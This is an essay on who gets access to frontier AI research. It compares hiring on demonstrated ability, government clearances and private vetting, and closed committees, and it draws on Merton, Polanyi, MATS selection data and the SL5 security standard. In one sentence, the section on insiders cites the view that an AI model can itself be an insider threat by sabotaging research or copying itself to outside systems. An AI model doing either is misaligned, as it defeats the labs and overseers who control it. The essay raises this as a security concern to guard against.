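# Who May Work on Advanced AI: Open Ability, Institutional Vetting and Closed Committees

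## What is being guarded, and the ways people are let in

Advanced AI research means designing, training and testing the most capable AI models. Most of it happens inside a few companies, called frontier labs. Anyone with a computer can take part in some of it. Companies and governments restrict the rest because they fear that a thief, a hostile state or a careless user could do serious harm with it. Access to the restricted work can go to anyone who shows the skill, to people an institution has checked, or to people a small group picks without publishing its reasons.

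A hypothetical applicant shows how much these systems differ. She is a 24-year-old programmer in California who never went to college. She taught herself machine learning from published papers, and engineers she has never met use the training code she put online. She is a naturalised American citizen with parents and a brother in China, whom she calls every week.

A lab that hires on ability would want to see a candidate's code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, to look at "what you can do, not where you learned to do it". About half of its technical staff have PhDs, and some employees never went to college. The company advises candidates to put independent research or open-source work at the top of their résumés. In the published process, candidates write code in a live interview and talk about their experience and motives,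 and no step concerns their families.

An institution would put two obstacles in her way, the first of which is the degree requirement. This varies even within one company. One research posting at Anthropic lists an advanced degree, an MS or PhD, among its qualifications, while the company's general policy for full-time roles asks for a bachelor's degree "or an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience". She would have to qualify through that equivalent combination.

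The other obstacle is her family. The job may also need a security clearance, a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. If so, American officials would apply the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the common criteria for all such decisions. Contact with a relative abroad counts against her under the foreign influence guideline if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation, and officials consider which country the relative lives in. "Deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties in the United States" count in her favour. If doubt remains, officials deny the clearance.

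An applicant with foreign ties could not easily predict the result. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2011) refused a clearance to a contractor whose in-laws lived in China. A judge at the Department of Defense (2017) considered another applicant's ties to Afghanistan under the same heading and granted access, but only to sensitive information, not classified information. Both applicants at least knew what the government held against them and could contest it.

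A closed committee might admit her by the afternoon because a member happens to use her code, or she might never learn that anyone had considered her. The nearest current example is the White House's "trusted partner" programme, whose members are companies rather than individuals and get the most advanced models before the public does. Outsiders seem to understand the programme poorly, judging by the headline of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

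### What a degree attests and what a clearance attests

*Self-selection* means people enter a field by choosing to and showing they can do the work, without first needing anyone's permission. *Credentialing* makes entry depend on an institution's mark of approval, such as a degree, licence, affiliation or clearance. *Vetting* means checking a person's history, contacts and conduct to judge whether they can be trusted with access. A *closed committee* is a small group that decides who gets access without publishing its criteria or reasons.

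A degree shows that someone is skilled, while a clearance shows that they are trusted. People tend to call both "credentials", which causes a good deal of confusion. The clearance guidelines have thirteen headings, including allegiance, foreign influence, debts, alcohol, drugs and the misuse of computers, but none covers a person's ability to do the job.

Conversely, strong credentials do not establish that someone is loyal. MIT, for example, does not assess its students' loyalty. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting a recording device in the company's headquarters. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) reported in the Washington Post article *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that the engineer had attended MIT and worked at Meta, and looked like an ideal candidate on paper. The engineer has not been convicted, and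 a single case does not show how common such things are. It is also unclear whether hiring was the weak point, because some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices since before late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

### Five levels of access

"Access to advanced AI" covers very different things, and different people control them.

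Published methods are the least guarded. Google's Brain team published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In *open platforms beat power plays*, Andrew Ng, who used to work with that team, credits this with starting the AI revolution. Nobody controls a method once it is in print. A lab can only decide whether to publish it, or hinder others in limited ways. Ng complains, for example, that Anthropic restricted developers from using its Fable 5 model to build competing language models.

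The next way in is a job at a frontier lab, which gives access to methods the lab has not published. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The labs control hiring, and they have begun to hire their own staff to watch for spies. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026).

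The government also controls access at this level, through export law. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, that counts as an export to the person's country, known as a deemed export. The programmer is a citizen, so the rule does not apply to her, wherever her parents live, but it can apply to a colleague on a work visa. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its own foreign staff also lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

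Labs also guard their unreleased models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three groups with a claim to special access: governments, independent evaluators who test for safety, and defenders who use models to find and fix holes in their own systems. Labs serve the defenders through trusted access programmes, which give approved outsiders models or abilities that the public does not get. Each lab decides for itself whom to approve and what to give them. For instance, when OpenAI announced the broad release of its Astra model in September, it at first reserved the strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

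Since June 2026 the US government has drawn some of them too, and at this level the closed committee already exists. An executive order set up a voluntary framework under which officials can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI went along with this but objected to it as a "long-term default", O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In August many details of the process were still confidential, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026). In December VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly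 than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime".

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A lab can log a user's questions and close the account, but anyone who copies the weights has the model and can keep it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it would take for labs to keep the weights of their closed models from the most capable spy agencies. It calls for weights to be held in sealed-off enclaves on a network with no outside connection, a physical limit on how much data can leave, two people to authorise any critical operation, and graded vetting of staff. This is a first draft of a standard for 2028 or 2029, not a description of current practice, and it leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough without the government's help.

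The most sensitive level is a finding that is dangerous in itself. It may fit on a few pages, and no one can take it back once it is public. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The finders control such a result at first, and the two companies shared that control by consulting the US government on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. At the time, officials were also asking labs to pause code-breaking research.

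The order is only rough. A thief can run a model immediately with stolen weights, but would have to train one first with a stolen training method. Given enough chips, data and engineers, though, the thief could use that method on one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some methods are in certain respects worth more than any single model. That is surely right for a state with large data centres, but a criminal gang would probably do better with the weights, unless it could find a buyer for the method.

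### Dual-use research, insiders and need-to-know

Much of this is difficult because harmful research usually cannot be separated from useful research. *Dual-use research* is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Research on AI models that find software flaws is a clear example, because defenders need the same information to patch a flaw as attackers need to exploit it. Safety testing is also dual-use. An employee who checks whether an unreleased model can help with a chemical weapon will see that help if the model can provide it.

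The problem is much older than AI, and physics, microbiology and cryptography have the longest experience with it. Physicists kept results on nuclear fission out of the journals during the Second World War, microbiologists have argued over whether to publish experiments that make viruses spread more easily, and academic cryptographers have since the 1970s published work that intelligence agencies would have preferred to keep secret.

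An *insider* is a person with authorised access who could steal, leak or sabotage. Many leaks need no bad intent, as when employees let information slip in casual talk or conference presentations. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the Transformer's central mechanism is compact enough to leak in one overheard phone call. The twenty experts RAND consulted for its study rated human routes, as opposed to hacking, as highly feasible for every class of adversary, from amateurs to the strongest states. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model as an insider if it sabotages research or copies itself to outside systems, a threat that background checks can't cover.

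The usual defence is *need-to-know*: each person gets only the information their own task requires, however senior or trusted they are. The engineer who cleans training data does not see the design of the next model, and the designer cannot access the servers that hold the weights. RAND's study calls this compartmentalization and treats it as the central principle for protecting methods, since it reduces the number of places where a secret is kept and the number of people who know all of it. It also makes each admission decision less risky, because a lab that trusts the wrong person loses the secrets in one compartment instead of all of them.

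Need-to-know does not suit AI research well. Many techniques are useless until engineers across the company apply them, so many people have to know about them. At the strictest levels in RAND's scheme, a lab would restrict its researchers' travel and communication, and few of them seem likely to stay under those conditions. A newer difficulty is that a capable internal model can produce, on request, information that was supposed to be kept separate. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log what staff type into their models and what the models return, as other industries log who opened which file.

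### Skill, trust and who judges

Any system for admitting people has to establish whether they can do the work, whether they will misuse or leak it, and who decides. None of the three systems does all of this well, which may be why organisations mix them. Anthropic, for example, hires on demonstrated work, asks for a degree in some postings, employs counterintelligence staff, and worked out privately with officials what to reveal about its cryptographic findings.

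Self-selection is best at identifying skill. Working code is direct evidence of skill, and a stranger can run it without relying on a university's judgment. But the code reveals almost nothing about intent, because a programmer who plans to sell the weights writes the same code as one who does not.

Vetting directly addresses misuse, though whether it finds the right people is a contested empirical question. Government vetting also gives a decent answer to the question of who judges, because the guidelines are public and a refused applicant can ask for a review, although the directive that contains the guidelines creates no right enforceable in court. Vetting does not test skill, so a person with no debts and no relatives abroad would pass even if they could not program. Employers use a degree requirement as a proxy for skill, but this excludes capable programmers who taught themselves.

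A closed committee can weigh skill and trust together for the few people its members know personally, and it can use intelligence too sensitive to include in a rejection letter. But it doesn't settle who should judge. RUSI's questions about tiered access to models largely apply here too: who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what can people do if they are denied access? If such a committee rejected the programmer, she could not tell whether the reason was her code, her parents or an old quarrel with a committee member, so she would have no identifiable error to correct and nowhere to appeal.

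## The case for letting ability decide

The case for judging the programmer by her code alone is older than AI. The American sociologist Robert Merton made it during the Second World War, when Nazi writers were dividing physics into Aryan and non-Aryan kinds. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes the norms that scientists hold each other to. The most relevant here is *universalism*, the norm that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, by checking it against observation and existing knowledge. The race, nationality, religion or class of whoever makes the claim is irrelevant. Merton wrote that a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the Haber process, a way of making ammonia that a chemist of Jewish descent had invented.

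Merton extended the norm from claims to people, arguing that careers should be open to talent because shutting people out for any reason other than lack of competence slows the growth of knowledge. His example is John Graunt, a tradesman who did early work on population statistics. When the Royal Society of London wanted to keep Graunt out, Charles II told its members to admit any other such tradesmen they found "without further ado".

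The argument is weakest where it moves from judging claims to judging people. Anyone can check a proof without knowing who wrote it, and checking it usually does no harm. But a new employee with access to model weights can do things with them that nobody has checked. Merton could treat competence as the only relevant trait because he thought the goal of science was more knowledge. For a lab that also wants to keep its weights from being stolen, honesty matters too.

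Merton knew how people abuse this reasoning. He observed that a regime that cannot show scientists are incompetent may instead exclude them as enemies of the state or the church, and he quoted a Nazi minister who defended dismissals this way. Someone who shares Merton's view can therefore accept that a thief should not get the job and still ask for evidence that having parents in China predicts theft.

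Another of Merton's norms is that findings are the common property of scientists and should not be kept secret. A frontier lab that hires purely on talent but keeps its methods to itself follows his norm on ability but breaks this one.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) gives a different reason for leaving scientists alone, namely that nobody else could direct them as well as they direct themselves. Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, compared research to a very large jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If each gets a full copy of the puzzle, the group does little better than its best member. The group is fastest when everyone works on one puzzle in sight of the others. Whenever somebody fits a piece, the rest look for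 what has become possible, and whoever sees the next move makes it. If a director assigned all the moves, the group could make only the ones that one person could see.

Some of Polanyi's evidence came from British universities. In 1945 the body that distributed their government grants asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. The exercise ended a year later with almost no effect. He preferred the way Manchester had filled its chair of physics over thirty years. Each time, the university simply chose the most eminent person it could attract, and so it acquired leaders in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays.

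This is thin support for Polanyi's claim that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill". Physicists built the atomic bomb under central direction. Polanyi also set aside the large amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories. Frontier AI labs are industrial laboratories, and their managers decide which experiments get the scarce chips. His argument fits published AI research much better, where people who have never met build on each other's papers and code. It also raises a serious objection to need-to-know rules, since his jigsaw method fails if the helpers cannot see the board.

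Polanyi opposed open entry, though. He thought that only firm control by scientific opinion kept out "cranks and dabblers", and he approved of referees who reject unsound papers and of universities that appoint people on the judgment of their peers. In his account, newcomers learn the trade from a master and have no superior only afterwards. His essay therefore supports letting researchers choose their own problems once they are in. It also supports having people who can read the programmer's code decide who gets in, rather than a security official or a general rule about degrees.

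Polanyi recalled that on a BBC radio programme in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and the atomic bomb followed within months. Polanyi concluded that nobody can steer research towards useful results. By the same reasoning, nobody can reliably predict which research will turn out to be dangerous, which leaves a vetting office unsure whom to vet and an open community unsure what it is giving away.

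### The hacker ethic

Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took judging by ability further than Merton's scientists did. Levy's *Hackers* (2010, first published in 1984) records the unwritten rules of the students who gathered around the university's TX-0 computer from the late 1950s. They used "hacker" to mean someone who programmed for love of it. They believed that access to computers should be unlimited, that information should be free, and that hackers should judge each other by their hacking, "not bogus criteria such as degrees, age, race, or position". They accepted a twelve-year-old, Peter Deutsch, but made visitors with impressive credentials prove themselves at the console first.

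The hackers could do this because they had an unusually good test. They competed, for example, to write the shortest routine for converting the computer's binary numbers to decimal. A clumsy programmer might need a hundred instructions. The group got stuck at about fifty, until a quiet hacker named Jensen pinned a version with forty-six to a bulletin board. Anyone could count the instructions and run the program, so Jensen's qualifications didn't matter. Some AI work can be tested this easily, such as making a training program run faster on the same chips, but much of it can't. It may take years to find out whether a researcher has chosen a promising problem.

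*When Hackers Were Heroes*, in Communications of the ACM, adds history that the hacker ethic leaves out. MIT was exceptional in having enough computers to spare a couple for students to play with, and the government had paid for the TX-0 to serve a military purpose. The hacker culture was exclusively male. Ability did decide who counted, but mostly among young men who had already got into one of the most selective universities in the country. By the late 1960s, with protesters outside, the hackers worked in a laboratory protected by steel barricades and electronic locks.

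The rules also covered only a small part of a person's character. Levy describes hackers who took electronic parts from the university's storage areas at night. He thought they were otherwise scrupulously honest, and they did not regard this as stealing.

### Ways into AI work without a degree

Several organisations now run some version of the hackers' test. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no earlier experience of machine learning, the company reports, and all its papers have engineers among the authors, often listed first. Many of the staff have PhDs, though, so a doctorate is clearly still a common way in. It is unclear from these figures whether the company prefers people with doctorates, or whether they apply more often or do better in the interviews.

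Fellowships give outsiders a longer trial than an interview can. Anthropic's fellowship in AI safety research requires no PhD, published papers or background in machine learning. Fellows get a mentor and about $15,000 a month of computing power. Over 35 per cent of past fellows later joined the company full-time. The company sees months of someone's research before it offers a job, which is probably the best evidence of skill an employer can get.

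The largest body of public data on such selection comes from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a fellowship that places people with established AI safety researchers. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS (2026), and about 120 received offers. A language model screened the applications and then scored those that passed. For experimental research, the score was 50 per cent research skills, 35 per cent technical execution and 15 per cent soft skills, with no separate component for degrees. The top 600 or so applicants could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked them.

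Open rules have not brought in many people like the programmer. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that in the four cohorts before that one, about 2 per cent of applicants had never been to college, while the share with doctorates rose from 20 to 28 per cent. The commentary on the same page describes a drift towards less credentialed applicants, but the figures for those four cohorts show the reverse. It is common, though, for participants not to have a doctorate. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that only 10 per cent of that cohort's 63 participants had one, and nearly half were still studying for a degree.

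An even more open route is to publish an idea and wait for someone to fund it. In 2022 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, encouraged newcomers to post their research ideas on a public forum. It was willing to fund, or find funders for, anyone whose ideas looked at all promising. Anyone can post without an invitation, but producing something worth posting takes free time, and this is the most practical objection to self-selection. A parent with two jobs may be as able as the programmer but have no code online.

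Fellowships partly answer that objection by paying participants. MATS currently offers a stipend of $19,200, a further $24,000 for computing, and free housing. But a paid place with a famous mentor soon becomes a credential. When MATS asked former fellows how the programme had helped them, 32 named better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The respondents volunteered to answer, and were probably the more successful fellows. Personal references also matter for getting into the programme. In MATS's own selection data, the references most strongly associated with success came from people at AI safety organisations.

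It is also hard to say how much the fellowships achieve. Three-quarters of pre-2026 MATS participants now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but many of them might have entered those fields anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 such programmes by an evaluation specialist from outside the field, criticises funders for supporting them on a large scale without knowing whether they work.

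### How well tests predict performance

Letting ability decide makes sense only if employers can measure ability. Psychologists who study hiring judge a test by its *validity coefficient*, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, usually measured by supervisors' ratings. A coefficient of 0 means the scores are useless for predicting performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Its square is the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for.

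Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reanalysed decades of such studies in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They estimated a coefficient of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. The estimates were 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.33 for work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the actual job. The usual figure for years of education is 0.10, from an older review by Schmidt and Hunter (1998). A candidate who scores in the top half has roughly a 64 per cent chance of performing in the top half if the coefficient is 0.42, and a 53 per cent chance if it is 0.10.

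The comparison favours testing people over counting their years of study, but it is only rough. Employers can rate only the people they hired, who resemble each other more than the applicants did. This lowers the measured correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews, such as Schmidt and Hunter's, which put work samples at 0.54, had adjusted too much. The 0.10 for education comes from Schmidt and Hunter's review, so it is not strictly comparable with the newer figures. It is also based on years of schooling across ordinary jobs, which makes it weak evidence on whether a doctorate helps someone do research.

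Results from AI safety research are less encouraging. Applicants to three successive MATS cohorts took the same commercial coding test, CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one between 70 and 78 per cent of the time. But once the fellows started work, their scores had almost no relation to their mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

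These correlations suggest that, above a fairly high bar, a better score on a timed test is a poor reason to prefer one applicant to another. They don't show that coding skill is worthless, because each rests on only 57 to 71 fellows, all of whom had passed a demanding selection.

The rest of the application hardly predicted mentors' ratings any better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the usable features together, including education, accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. Those figures are probably too high, because a model with several inputs and fewer than 70 people will fit some of the noise. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, but MATS found that a publication record was the most consistent signal, which mildly supports judging people by their public work. The analysts advise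 using applications to rule out the weakest candidates and accepting that fine ranking among the best is largely guesswork. Mentors' ratings are a blunt measure too, since a single general impression explains 60 to 70 per cent of the differences in them.

All of this research measures performance, not trustworthiness, and a spy has every reason to perform well. The closest measure of trustworthiness in the MATS data is a rating for "mission alignment", which fell slightly as coding scores rose in all three cohorts (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Admissions could produce this pattern without good programmers caring less about safety. If a programme admits some people for outstanding code and others for outstanding commitment, the two qualities will be negatively correlated among those it admits, even if they are unrelated among people in general.

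### More critics, more errors found

Supporters of openness also believe it makes AI safer. Open-source programmers have long held that the more people read a program, the sooner someone notices its flaws. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, applied this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities. Goertzel was then leading OpenCog, an attempt to build such a system in public. He and Pitt doubted that any method could guarantee a friendly system and looked for ways to improve the odds. One was open development, with many outsiders examining the work. The systems being built in 2012 were far too weak to be worth stealing, so supporters risked little by making this argument.

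The next well-known version of the argument, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), responded to a proposal that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their developers. Howard, who co-founded fast.ai and teaches machine learning to programmers through it, began from the premise that a capable model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can make such a tool impossible to misuse. He argued that a government that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a restricted service. The few people inside the companies would still have the full model, and they would become very powerful if AI did.

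Howard's alternative was to share the models. He argued that most people are not criminals, and that if experts in computer security and biological weapons all had full access, they would find more dangers and defences than a handful of employees could. He wanted the law to regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive equipment. For instance, if a criminal could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, securing all such printers would be a big job, but much smaller than policing the world's computers.

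This argument is about releasing models, which is a separate question from whom to hire. A lab could publish everything or nothing, whether it recruits on code alone or vets everyone. The two questions are connected because people can select themselves for the work only if they have something to learn from and practise on. The programmer learned from published papers, and without access to a capable model she could not show that she is good at finding its faults. Andrew Ng recently raised the same worry when he complained that Anthropic restricted what developers could build with Fable 5.

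How much more critics improve safety depends on how well the flaws they find can be fixed. With ordinary software, the person who finds a flaw tells the maintainers, who send out a fix, and most users end up safer. This works much less well for models whose weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Howard conceded that no open model could offer the safety guarantees the proposal demanded, but replied that defenders would have the same tools as attackers. That helps where defence is quick and cheap, but much less against a new pathogen, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to make and distribute a vaccine.

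He also urged governments to wait and learn, because he thought they had time. His essay cites an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 is below 1 per cent. The belief that they had time was easier to hold in 2023 than in December 2026, with Anthropic and OpenAI withholding their code-breaking methods.

His point about incentives has held up better. If only a few organisations have the most powerful models, he wrote, people who want power will try to get jobs in those organisations or in the government departments that supervise them. Restricting access therefore makes every restricted post more attractive to the people the restriction is meant to keep out. Openness reduces the reward for infiltration but does not remove it. In 2024, a volunteer who had spent years earning trust through useful work on xz, a widely used open-source compression tool,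 turned out to have planted a backdoor in it.

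## The case for vetting by institutions

The volunteer who planted the backdoor in xz had shown skill for years. Supporters of vetting conclude that institutions should check people's trustworthiness separately from their ability, before giving them access to anything valuable. They also want the checks to continue afterwards, because people and their circumstances change.

Supporters of institutional vetting start from how much one person can steal. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by researchers from RAND, the security firm Irregular and elsewhere, observes that model weights may be worth billions of dollars and that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. Firing the insider would not recover a copied model. The agenda cites a former Google engineer, since convicted, who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets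 for China's benefit.

The risk of theft also depends on how many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. If 2,000 people have access, the chance that at least one does it is about 18 per cent a year. Vetting that halved each person's risk would lower this to about 10 per cent, while limiting access to 50 people would lower it to 0.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate at AI labs, but small individual risks add up when many people have access. This is why RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) made it a priority to reduce that number, and why security specialists treat vetting as an addition to need-to-know rules.

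Most technology companies check only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. These checks would catch a convicted embezzler, but not an engineer who has large gambling debts or has been approached by a foreign intelligence service. Government investigators look much further, into travel, mental health treatment and social media. They may use a polygraph, and someone who gives a false answer can face legal consequences as well as lose the job.

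The AI security specialists who ranked priorities for the agenda placed government-supported background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Tamper-proof hardware for storing weights was among the top ten for importance. Only 14 people took part in the workshop, so the exact positions mean little.

### Before, during and after employment

Specialists call this work *personnel security*. Martin and Mercer (2025) describe a simple model of it in *I'm Sorry Dave*. Martin used to run the British government body that advised on protecting national infrastructure. In the model, employers take *pre-trust measures* before giving a person access. They verify the applicant's identity, check for a criminal record, confirm the education and jobs on the résumé, and may look for heavy debts or ties to hostile groups. *In-trust measures* continue for as long as the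 person has access, and include software that flags unusual behaviour, tools that stop data from leaving, and a confidential way for colleagues to report a worry. Both kinds of measures depend on *foundations*, such as governance and a culture in which people take security seriously.

Measures that continue after hiring deserve at least as much attention as hiring checks, because most known insider threats turned against their employers after joining. An employee may later run into debt, fall out with a manager or face threats against relatives abroad, and a hiring check cannot find problems that do not yet exist. Known cases probably understate deliberate infiltration, because skilled infiltrators are the hardest insiders to catch. Anthropic warned in a filing before its stock market listing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, according to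 *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

Government laboratories ask their staff to do part of this checking themselves. *DOE Reporting Requirements* (2026), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, lists dozens of things staff must report. These include living with any foreign national for more than 30 days, whatever the relationship, and travelling to any country where they expect to discuss sensitive subjects with people from a listed country. Because such rules depend on honesty, they work best for an employee who has drifted into an awkward friendship and would welcome advice, and are least likely to catch someone who has already decided to spy.

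Access also tends to grow unnoticed. Employees who change roles often keep their old permissions, a problem security staff call *privilege creep*. A lab might vet someone properly for a low-risk job and discover five years later that the same person can access the model weights. It can prevent this by cancelling old permissions whenever people change roles and vetting them again when they take on more sensitive work.

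Martin and Mercer's model has no separate stage for when employees leave, which is a serious gap for an industry whose researchers move between rivals. On an employee's last day, a lab can close accounts, collect the laptop and remind the employee of any confidentiality agreement, but it cannot recover what the employee remembers. Nobody can memorise model weights, but RAND notes that training methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them far harder to contain. California courts generally refuse to enforce a promise not to work for a competitor, so labs there have to rely mainly on the duty to keep secrets.

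Martin and Mercer acknowledge that many established practices in personnel security have only a limited basis in research, and they call the evidence on the origins of insider risk flimsy. Their model is a sensible list of the points at which trust can fail, but it does not show that any particular check works.

### Five levels of staff in the SL5 standard

The SL5 standard applies the model to AI labs in more detail than any lab has published. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale. At that level, a lab should be able to resist an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

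Thiergart and colleagues also sort a lab's staff into five *sensitivity levels*. The lab assigns each position a level based on how close the job comes to the guarded models and the systems that protect them, and reviews these levels every year. Whoever holds the position must pass the checks for its level. Each level adds duties to those of the levels below it.

| Level of position | Checks before access | Monitoring | Added duties |
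|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background questionnaire and basic checks | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledging that the lab monitors staff |
| 3 | Questionnaire and deeper checks | Closer than at level 2 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Questionnaire, plus interviews with the candidate and referees | Closer than at level 3 | Giving notice of travel; accepting two-person approval |
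| 5 | As at level 4 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most closely guarded systems | Special rules for those who guard the weights; restrictions after leaving |

Everyone from level 1 upwards would fill in the questionnaire, a private version of the SF-86 form that the government uses for clearances. One SF-86 question, quoted by ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, covers close or continuing contact over the past seven years with any foreign national to whom the applicant or the applicant's spouse is bound by "affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". Such a form is meant to reveal ties like the programmer's weekly calls to China. A lab could check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully consult.

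The lab would repeat the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, and sooner if someone moved to a higher level or monitoring turned up a problem. Since these intervals are similar, the levels differ mainly in how thorough the checks are and how closely the lab monitors people.

Requiring two people to approve critical operations, or *dual authorisation*, offers some protection even when vetting misjudges someone's character. The lab can enforce it by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two must hold level 5. A corrupt engineer would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation particularly important because private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries. It works only if the second person reads what they approve, and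 someone who receives forty requests a day may stop reading them.

A similar rule applies to the rooms where staff can reach protected information. Only people at level 5 may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including those at level 4, needs a level 5 escort throughout, and the lab logs what they do.

This looks hard to run. Labs would develop and train models on the sealed-off network, and all its terminals would be in those rooms, so ordinary researchers would need either an escort all day or level 5 status, which is supposed to be for the custodians of the weights. A lab in a hurry would probably promote many researchers to level 5, and the levels would then limit access much less.

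Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but they doubt that it is strong enough. Their doubt is reasonable, because private investigators cannot buy information held in an intelligence agency's files, such as a record that a candidate has met a foreign spy. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal powers.

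The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a draft of later wording, gives labs two options. They could run the five levels themselves, or they could enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates people and decides on their access. The partnership would give the strongest assurance but might require new law. Gekker and colleagues describe a middle option, in which officials would carry out parts of a clearance investigation, such as a search for foreign intelligence ties, without issuing a clearance.

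None of these options settles how to screen people from abroad, and the standard does not define equivalent screening for non-US citizens or for staff in foreign offices. This is a large omission for a lab with many foreign researchers, because much of the evidence about their earlier lives is in other countries.

### Screening for contacts instead of nationality

The deemed-export rule already requires American companies to consider an employee's nationality before showing that person controlled technology. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have done so for decades. In a July 2026 article for Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel recommend that AI labs adopt the *technology control plans* those organisations use, which set out in writing who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department's guidance lists six elements: management commitment,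 physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan singles out the few cases that need a licence and leaves most staff free to work.

For screening, Khawam and Schnabel point to a test in the American arms-export rules. Under one provision, nationality alone does not rule out access, and organisations screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a person might pass technology on.

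This is closer to what Merton would have wanted, because it requires evidence about the individual. It would not necessarily help the programmer, an American citizen who would pass a nationality test but has weekly contact with Chinese nationals. A Chinese citizen who left China as a child and has no family there would fail the nationality test but pass the contacts test. The contacts test is better because it is based on something a foreign government could exploit. But immigrants would still attract most of the scrutiny, and much depends on whether reviewers can tell a call to one's mother from a paid consulting job in Shenzhen.

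Khawam and Schnabel would also give more scrutiny to people who could do more harm. Three hypothetical employees of the same lab show how this might work.

The first is an accountant in the payroll office, who handles neither weights nor unreleased models. The lab would check only her immigration status and whether her name is on the government's lists of restricted people. The SL5 standard would also require her to complete the long questionnaire and repeat the process every 18 months. That seems excessive if her access really is so limited.

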